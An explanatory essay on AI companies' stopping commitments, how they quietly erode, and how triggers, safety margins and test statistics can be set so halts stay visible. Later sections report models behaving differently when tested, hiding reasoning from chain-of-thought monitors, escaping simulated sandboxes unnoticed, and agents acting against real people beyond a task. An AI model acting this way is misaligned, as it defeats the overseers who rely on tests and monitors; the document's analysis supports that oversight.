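# Designing AI capability limits that stop visibly instead of eroding quietly

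## What a stopping commitment is and how it can lapse

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to stop work on a model if it becomes too dangerous. In such a stopping commitment, a company promises to halt the training, internal use or release of its models when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The restart condition is what the company must show before it may continue. Companies usually set out both conditions in a safety framework, a longer document that also describes which capabilities they regard as dangerous, how they test for them and which safeguards they will put in place. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three deal with catastrophes rather than everyday harms. In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic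 (2023) had in mind events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A company can keep such a promise by halting openly when the trigger condition is met. Quiet erosion happens when the promise instead loses its force gradually, with no event or notice to alert outsiders.

### The stages at which a company can stop

A model passes through several stages, and halting one does not necessarily halt the others. In pre-training, a large cluster of computers spends weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts tasks such as writing code or operating software, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the model may already be acting through tools before it is finished. In internal use, the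 company's staff run the model, often to help with research on the next one. Release gives outsiders access through an app or a paid interface or, for open models, by letting anyone download the weights. These stages can overlap, since staff may use an early version while training continues.

The source of the danger determines whether a developer has to halt a model's release, its internal use, or its training. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Containment risks include theft of the weights and the model escaping during internal use. Withholding a release does not prevent theft, so Anthropic required security against theft before training a dangerous model, and protection against misuse before using it at all, inside or outside the company.

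OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set different limits. It gave each model a risk score of low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could not deploy a model that scored above "medium" with safeguards, or continue developing one that scored above "high" with them. It could therefore keep developing a model that scored "high" with safeguards, but could not deploy it. The framework defined deployment as release for external impact and development as work to enhance the technology, so neither rule clearly covered a finished model that only OpenAI's staff used.

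### If a model can do X

Most stopping commitments take the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place, or we stop." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In it, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological or similar weapon of catastrophic power. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model meets the threshold if the person's chance of success with its help exceeds something like 10 percent.

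Y has two parts. Users determined to get such advice must reliably fail, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the weights. The second part matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky noted that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because by the time a model clearly has the capability, the company is already storing the model.

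A company has to halt only if it fails to finish its safeguards in time, and the prospect of halting is supposed to give it a reason to finish them. There is some evidence that this works. Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with weapons. But when a company goes years without a halt, it is hard to tell from outside whether it stayed ahead of the danger or had a trigger that could not fire.

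### Where the promises came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. It said a good policy would cover the limits beyond which scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the tests, the response (including readiness to pause) and accountability. Part of the appeal was political, since people who disagreed about the risk could support the same rule. Those who expected danger soon could support it because it would stop development if dangerous capabilities appeared, and those who thought the worry overblown could support it because they expected it to be little burden. METR was already concerned about quiet erosion, and asked that changes to a policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

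Anthropic, which had taken advice from ARC Evals, published its first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) made a softer commitment, which the company could have kept without halting anything. If a model reached the test thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

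A few days later, on 21 May 2024, the promise spread beyond these three when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable. In the extreme, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had published a framework by September 2026.

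The frameworks have changed a great deal since. By May 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and reached version 3.3 of its RSP. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and added a new tier of capability levels in April 2026. The early texts still show most clearly how a stopping commitment is supposed to work, but they are a poor guide to what any company promises now.

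### A visible stop and a quiet lapse

A visible stop is a dated event with a stated reason and a restart condition. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training, citing a security incident and an upcoming model's possible hacking ability. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. Because OpenAI disclosed these details, outsiders can dispute whether the pause was long enough or the evidence strict enough.

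Quiet erosion leaves no such event. The framework stays on the company's website under the same name but no longer requires a halt that it once did. This need not involve bad faith, and not every revision is erosion. Karnofsky saw the early commitments as prototypes that people would have to correct as they learned. Outsiders need to be able to tell a correction from a retreat, and the company's own account is often not enough for that. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked each material change against what the company had published about the revision. The companies had not identified 64 percent of the changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention counts as disclosure, and three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person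 coded independently.

A commitment can erode in four ways: the company rewrites the text, reinterprets the threshold, skips or delays the test, or uses an exception. The examples below come mostly from Anthropic, largely because it keeps a detailed public log of its changes and lapses. By contrast, xAI revised its framework four times, by Zhu's count, without giving any account of the changes.

The edit that rewrites a commitment can be very small. In May 2025, the same month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of protection against theft that it required for its more dangerous models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it was meant to stop, according to the version log in Anthropic (2026). The new footnote excluded all sophisticated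 insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic disclosed the change in its log, called it minor and published a marked-up copy. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic required "ASL-3 security" would not have noticed the change, because the label stayed the same.

A threshold can move without a change in wording if the wording is ambiguous. Version 3.0 of the RSP had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. The second is probably easier to reach, since research also depends on computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning and wrote it into version 3.1, which it presented as a clarification. If it had settled the question in an internal meeting instead, the threshold would have moved with no change to the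 published text.

Commitments to test can also lapse. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The delay was trivial and the argument may well be right, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by loosening it. The review also found a less obvious lapse. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering, and a test without them can miss the capability it is meant to detect even if it runs on schedule.

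The last way a commitment can lapse is through an exception. Anthropic's first RSP allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. No public record shows that it ever used the clause. METR had proposed a similar exception, and wanted any company that invoked it to tell its employees, its board and state authorities outright that its scaling was no longer safe. An exception used on those terms would be about as visible as a halt. Google DeepMind, by contrast, could have chosen its "additional protocols" over a halt without having to announce the choice.

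### Why verification is the weak link

Every if-then commitment depends on whether a model has a specified capability. Verification covers the tests, monitoring and outside checks that show whether it does and whether the safeguards work. If nobody can tell whether the model has the capability, the commitment is never triggered, and the company can keep building without breaking its promise.

The ideal test for the weapons example would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test, but researchers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. These tasks are slow and expensive, so most testing in 2024, as Karnofsky described it for the Carnegie Endowment, relied on something much easier, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model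 that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be.

This was tolerable while models did badly. By February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic responded by putting the safeguards in place without waiting for proof. That rule is sensible when the safeguards exist and the company can afford them. It is much harder to follow when they don't exist, because the company would have to halt a valuable project on evidence that it cannot call conclusive.

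Models may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More effort cannot close this gap entirely. Anthropic conceded in its first RSP that no test could put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

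The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not settle who would make the assessment. Under the first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each company decided for itself how to respond to an assessment's result. OpenAI planned independent audits of its risk scores, but its own advisory group, leadership or board would decide how often they took place.

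## Setting a trigger that outsiders can check

How much outsiders can check depends on the kind of trigger. A company can tie its halt to the compute a training run uses (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP), a test score, experts' judgement of a capability, an incident, or a date. An ideal trigger would let outsiders see when a model meets it, be hard for the company to reinterpret, and take effect while there was still time to act, but no single kind does all three.

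| Trigger | Can an outsider see it? | Can the company reinterpret it? | Does it fire early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, through outside estimates | Partly, through what it counts as training | At first, but less reliably each year |
| Test score | Yes, if the company publishes the test and the result | Yes, by changing the test or testing less thoroughly | Yes, with a large enough safety margin |
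| Expert judgement | Only through the reasons the company gives | Easily | Depends on how cautious the experts are |
| Incident | If it happens in public or the company reports it | Partly, through what it counts as an incident | No, because something has already gone wrong |
| Date | Yes | Hardly | Only by luck |

Dates and incidents work best as a backup to other triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to re-approve its stricter safeguards at least once a year, whatever its tests showed. But a company can keep a date and change what has to happen on it. Google DeepMind promised in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) to update the document at least once a year, but in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) it promised only to review it. This probably changed little in practice, since the earlier "update" was already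 an assessment that might lead to no changes.

An incident trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong, but a minor incident can warn of a major one, as with the security incident that contributed to OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training. Anthropic (2023) also planned to stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it discovered after release that the model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities.

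The same policy contained an unusually concrete test-score trigger. Anthropic would consider a model to show early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded on 50 percent of the tasks listed in the appendix. Anyone with the model and the tasks could have repeated the test. The result would still have depended on how hard the testers tried, so Anthropic counted whatever the model could do after extra training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training run.

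### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, so a compute trigger can fire before a dangerous model exists. Outsiders can also estimate a run's compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same capability takes less compute every year because developers find better algorithms and data. In Epoch AI's most recent estimate, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho put the improvement in training efficiency at around 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. Ho stressed that this was a personal best guess.

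Suppose a company promises to halt before any training run of 10^26 FLOP, because that is what a dangerous model would take today. If the compute needed falls 10x a year, an equally dangerous model would take 10^25 FLOP a year from now and 10^24 the year after, and the company could build it without coming near the threshold. After two years, the model would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the low end of Ho's range (2x a year) and 4 × 10^22 at the high end (50x a year), which is 1/2,500 of the threshold.

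Other estimates do not narrow this down much. An older estimate of 3x a year is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, estimates 16x to 60x for models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10x but a range of 2x to 400x, using a method that its authors consider quite unreliable. Companies often keep their compute secret, and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend.

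The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: a switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. In one of its comparisons, which Ho cites, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as the older one at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that holds generally, small developers gain less than the headline rate suggests, and the threshold stays useful for longer in their case. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions for large models rest on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude further. A company therefore can't set a sensible schedule for lowering its threshold in advance and would have to keep measuring the efficiency gains.

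Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. A fixed compute threshold therefore soon catches every new frontier model, including harmless ones, while missing dangerous models trained more efficiently. It can even miss the newer of two models from the same company. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

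A company would also have to decide which training compute counts toward the threshold. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. If a company counts only the compute used to train the small model itself, that model can stay far below a threshold that the large model would have crossed.

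*The Closing Window* (2026), which deals with government limits on training, describes how regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and how dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for dangerous training, compute limits would probably become unworkable. For a company's own commitment, compute is more useful for deciding when to test a model than when to stop.

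### How far below the danger a trigger must sit

A trigger set at exactly the dangerous level fires too late, because the company tests only now and then and needs time to respond. The trigger therefore has to be set below that level, by a margin that is easy to calculate with some simplification.

Suppose a capability doubles every d months, the company tests every t months, and the safeguards take r months to build. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger level the day after a test. The company finds out t months later. If it keeps training while it builds the safeguards, another r months go by before they are ready, and by then the capability has grown by a factor of 2^((t + r)/d). For it to end up no higher than the dangerous level:

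trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−(t + r)/d)

With a doubling time of four months and a test every three months, the trigger is about 59 percent of the dangerous level if r is zero. That is the case for a company that has its safeguards ready or will stop training as soon as the result comes in. If the safeguards take another three months and training continues, t + r is six months and the trigger drops to about 35 percent.

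A promise to halt can therefore replace part of the margin. A company with its trigger at 59 percent and its safeguards three months away has to stop for those three months. With the trigger at 35 percent, it can keep going if the safeguards are finished on time. These percentages depend heavily on how long testing takes and how fast capability grows. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish its assessment within about a month, and adding that month lowers the 59 percent trigger to 50 percent. If capability doubled every two months instead of four, the 35 percent trigger would fall to 12.5 percent.

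Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six for some of its tests, which were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If such gains doubled a capability every four months, then under this formula the trigger would have had to fall from 59 percent to 35 percent to give the same protection.

### Timing tests by effective compute

Testing on fixed dates works poorly when progress speeds up, so Anthropic timed its first tests mainly by growth in "effective compute", roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training technique. If a company doubles its hardware budget and finds a training method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic promised to test after every 4x increase, even in the middle of a training run, and aimed to set its triggers 6x below the dangerous level.

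In the formula's terms, the trigger was at about 17 percent of the dangerous level. In the worst case, the model would grow 4x past the trigger before a test caught it, leaving room for another 1.5x while the tests ran. That left almost no time to build safeguards, and Anthropic said it would pause training if they were not ready. Google DeepMind's first framework left even less room. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to set both the test interval and the minimum buffer at 6x. With the minimum buffer, a model could reach the dangerous level just as the test began.

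With this method, faster progress automatically brings more frequent tests. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 10x, effective compute grows 50x a year, or 4x about every four months. With Ho's range for efficiency, the interval could be three to seven months. Multiplying the two rates is crude and may count some gains twice, since part of the measured efficiency comes from scaling up.

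Outsiders can hardly check any of this, however, because a company works out effective compute from its own measurements, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It also had no way to express gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools in the same unit, so it used six months of calendar time for those. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy around written risk reports, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

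### Capability has no single scale

The formula treats a capability as a quantity that can double. Training compute can double, but it is hard to say what 59 percent of the ability to help someone build a weapon would mean. A model's abilities also don't rise together. Bengio and colleagues describe them as "jagged", since leading systems manage some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. A company would need a separate trigger for each dangerous capability, and probably a separate estimate of how fast each one grows.

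Even with a good scale, a percentage can be the wrong kind of margin. Epoch AI's index scores models in points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 in September 2026. The best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared. If danger began at 180 points, a company testing every three months would need its trigger at 176.5, because the best models gain 3.5 points in that time. A trigger set at 59 percent of 180 would be at about 107, far below today's best models, and would have fired long ago.

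A margin measured in months carries over from one scale to another. The company should set the trigger at the level it expects its models to reach t + r months before they become dangerous. That expectation can be badly wrong when a new technique arrives. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI's index suggested a rate of about 6 points a year, and a margin based on that rate would have been less than half the size needed. It is safer to assume the fastest recent rate. The trigger must also be lower if tests understate what a model can do. If they reveal only 80 percent of a capability, a trigger at 59 percent has to move to about 48 percent.

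Companies have no agreed unit for measuring these margins, although OpenAI has proposed a common measure of progress. Until they agree on one, an outsider can check a margin only if the company publishes its test interval, its estimate of how long the safeguards will take, and the rate of progress it assumed.

### How Google DeepMind's threshold lost its number

One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework covers AI that speeds up AI research. Such a model could help its holder build more powerful models before anyone has prepared for them. Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) set the level at a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The "e.g." made the number an example rather than a strict limit, but readers knew what size of change the company had in mind and what to compare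 it with.

Version 3.0 followed seven months later. The level now applied to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording omitted the 2x figure, the years 2020 to 2024 and the word "can".

Omitting the baseline years from a trigger matters almost as much as omitting the number. Suppose AI progressed by 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, by 1.5 units in 2025 and by 2 in 2026. Progress in 2026 would be twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, about 1.85 times the 2020 to 2025 average, and about 1.33 times the 2025 rate. Each of these baselines is a "historical rate", and a baseline that includes recent years rises as progress accelerates.

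Removing "can" also means the threshold is reached later. Under version 2.0, a model crossed it by being able to double the pace of research, even if nobody had yet used it that way, whereas under version 3.0 the acceleration has to have happened. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches the level, but for this capability it may base them on information about its own research progress instead of test scores, and outsiders cannot see that information.

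The company announced the new version in a blog post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. They did not mention the missing number, so a reader could discover the change only by comparing the two versions of the framework. Zhu does not count such vague notice as disclosure under the stricter of two standards.

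Parts of the revision made the framework sharper or stronger. The full-automation level had referred to automating "the AI R&D pipeline" at a competitive cost. It now referred to automating the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, which is easier to picture and test. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the research thresholds. But the threshold for helping with cyberattacks also lost a number. It had specified cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more, and now required "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

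Version 3.1 kept the same wording. A new tier of lower levels came with it in April 2026, but none of them was for research acceleration.

It is arguable whether the old threshold would have fired by now. On Epoch AI's index, 14 points a year is about 2.3 times the 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and a critic could have asked why that did not count. Google DeepMind could reasonably have replied that the threshold required AI to have caused the acceleration, or to be able to, and that the jump came with a new technique that human researchers may have found on their own. With no number and no fixed baseline, it is harder for a critic to begin that argument.

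### The case for judgement

There are good reasons not to base the decision on a number alone. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them equally good at real work, and many tests stop distinguishing between strong models within a year or two. The 2x threshold could also mislead, because progress could double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, or AI could take over much of the research while other bottlenecks kept the overall pace the same. Experts who can see inside the company can account for these problems better than a formula can.

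Google DeepMind made a version of this argument for using internal evidence. With most dangerous capabilities, outsiders may try harder than the company's testers to draw them out of a model, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google did not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it should be able to tell from its own experience whether a model can do it. This seems right as far as it goes, and the company acknowledged that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". But outsiders then have to rely on indirect signs, such as the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which Codex contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. That suggests AI is helping, but it falls far short of measuring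 the overall pace of AI research.

Companies already rely heavily on judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. The scoring was partly subjective and covered companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Still, if a company has never stated how much risk it accepts, outsiders cannot tell when it starts accepting more.

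Judgement is easier to trust when doubt counts against the company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying it, decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. If the company could not make a written case that it was, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

It also helps to require a company to disclose publicly when its judgement overrules a number. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a danger test halted training and the company's experts then concluded that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, but the company had to update the published policy before training resumed. Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, but its disclosure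 rules do not require it to tell anyone. Google DeepMind could have kept "2x from 2020-2024 rates" as a tripwire with a requirement similar to Anthropic's, so that it had to publish its reasons whenever progress passed that mark and it decided that AI was not the cause.

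## Stopping when tests can no longer show that a model is safe

A trigger works well when a model clearly passes or fails its test. For the strongest models, many results now fall in between, and a company has to decide in advance how to treat them. It can halt only if its tests show that the model is dangerous (a proof-of-danger rule), or halt unless they show that the model is safe (a proof-of-safety rule).

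### What each rule does with an inconclusive test

The two rules differ only when the evidence is weak or missing.

| State of the evidence | Proof-of-danger rule | Proof-of-safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| The tests show that the model is dangerous | Halt | Halt |
| The tests show that the model is safe | Continue | Continue |
| The tests are inconclusive | Continue | Halt |
| Nobody could run the tests | Continue | Halt |

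Under a proof-of-safety rule, a company that can no longer show that a model is safe can usually continue if it already has the safeguards a dangerous model would need and puts them in place.

The tests a developer needs may be unavailable. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around 1 October. A developer waiting for one of the paused evaluations would have had no result, and under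 a proof-of-danger rule it could have gone ahead.

The rule also affects how thoroughly a company tests. If only proof of danger can stop a model, more thorough testing can lead to a halt and gains the company nothing. A company that must prove its model is safe has a reason to close gaps in its testing, because each gap weakens its case.

The drawback of the proof-of-safety rule is false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that the tests are inconclusive for 40 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 2 dangerous and 38 harmless models in doubt. The proof-of-danger rule lets both dangerous models through. The proof-of-safety rule stops them, along with the 38 harmless ones.

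Whether that is worth it depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that a model with an inconclusive result is dangerous, D the damage if a dangerous model goes ahead, and H the cost of halting a harmless one. Halting is worthwhile when

p × D > (1 − p) × H

In the example p is 5 percent, so halting is justified only if D is more than 19 times H. If a catastrophe costs $200 billion, roughly the scale considered in Anthropic's first policy, and a needless halt costs $1 billion, a 0.5 percent chance of danger is enough to justify halting. The $1 billion figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that halting prevents the damage, which it may not do if a rival soon builds the same model.

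Both rules get worse as tests get weaker. Once every result is inconclusive, the tests no longer affect the decision, because a rule that stops only for proven danger lets every model through and a proof-of-safety rule stops them all. A company facing an endless halt will look hard for an exception or a convenient reinterpretation, so a proof-of-safety rule probably won't last unless testing keeps up with the models.

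In early August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Because of that doubt, the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra's hacking capabilities were critical. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely by itself. A rule that required proof of danger before acting would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks. This is only one case, though, and the result was clear because hacking ability is easier to demonstrate safely than the ability to help with a biological weapon.

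### Why fewer tests can clear a model

Tests lose their value when they saturate, meaning nearly every strong model passes. Suppose a dangerous model would pass an easy biology test 99 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of harmless models pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 20, and a fail divides them by 95. Once 95 percent of harmless models know enough biology to pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so the company learns almost nothing from it. A fail would still be evidence that a model is harmless, but strong models hardly ever fail.

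Anthropic's quick biology tests had reached roughly this state by February 2026. Harder tests help for a while, but models soon do well on those too. Bengio and colleagues reported that at the start of 2025 coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer just under ten minutes, and a year later some that take about half an hour. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, found that AI was becoming competitive with human experts in the areas it studied. Beyond that level, it gets difficult to find people who can write the questions and mark the answers.

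A harder test does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can pass every one, so a perfect record is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. AISI's December 2026 study of monitoring found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being observed.

Developers have partly made up for weak tests by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes its intermediate steps. A second AI can scan this text for signs of a bad plan. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research from Anthropic and others had found that it doesn't always. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn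 to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews, that monitoring was likely to get harder. By December, AISI had measurements from its own testing, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

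凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and it means a model can do much more thinking that no monitor can read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and had no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

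In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model in the study, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

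The 45 percent figure leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of all its runs. If refusals were equally common in that sandbox, the model got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI also tested a pre-release version without its usual protections. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. But a company that used a similar monitor as proof of safety would have had good reason to rely on it less by the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

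Pretraining may be part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, each stronger base model will tend to be harder to monitor, even if its developer avoids training it to hide anything.

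### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a company wants to show that a model almost never misbehaves, and it runs n tests without a single failure. If the model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

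p ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 clean trials.

The most capable models do so many tasks that even a low failure rate can produce many failures. At a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 allows almost 100 failures a day. For a failure that could cause a catastrophe, a company might want a rate below one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion trials without a failure.

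If the model recognises some of the tests, the evidence shrinks further. Say it recognises a share q of them and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining (1 − q)n trials carry any information, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − q)n)

With q at 0.9, the 30,000 trials count for only 3,000, and the company can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. It needs 300,000 trials to restore the original bound, or three million if q is 0.99.

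Usually nobody knows q. The formula needs a maximum for q, but counting the times a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a minimum, because it can suspect one without writing so. If q could be anything up to 1, the formula gives no useful bound, however many trials the company runs. Less informative reasoning makes this worse, because these remarks are one of the few signs of test recognition that researchers can see. The problem may be worse still if models mainly recognise the tests that offer a strong temptation. The unrecognised trials would then be the mild ones, and a clean record on those would be weak evidence of how a model behaves under strong temptation.

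The trials must also be independent. Developers often make thousands of tests by varying a few hundred scenarios, and a model that behaves well in one version of a scenario will probably behave well in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 scenarios in 100 versions each and ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 30,000 trials count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the company can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 900.

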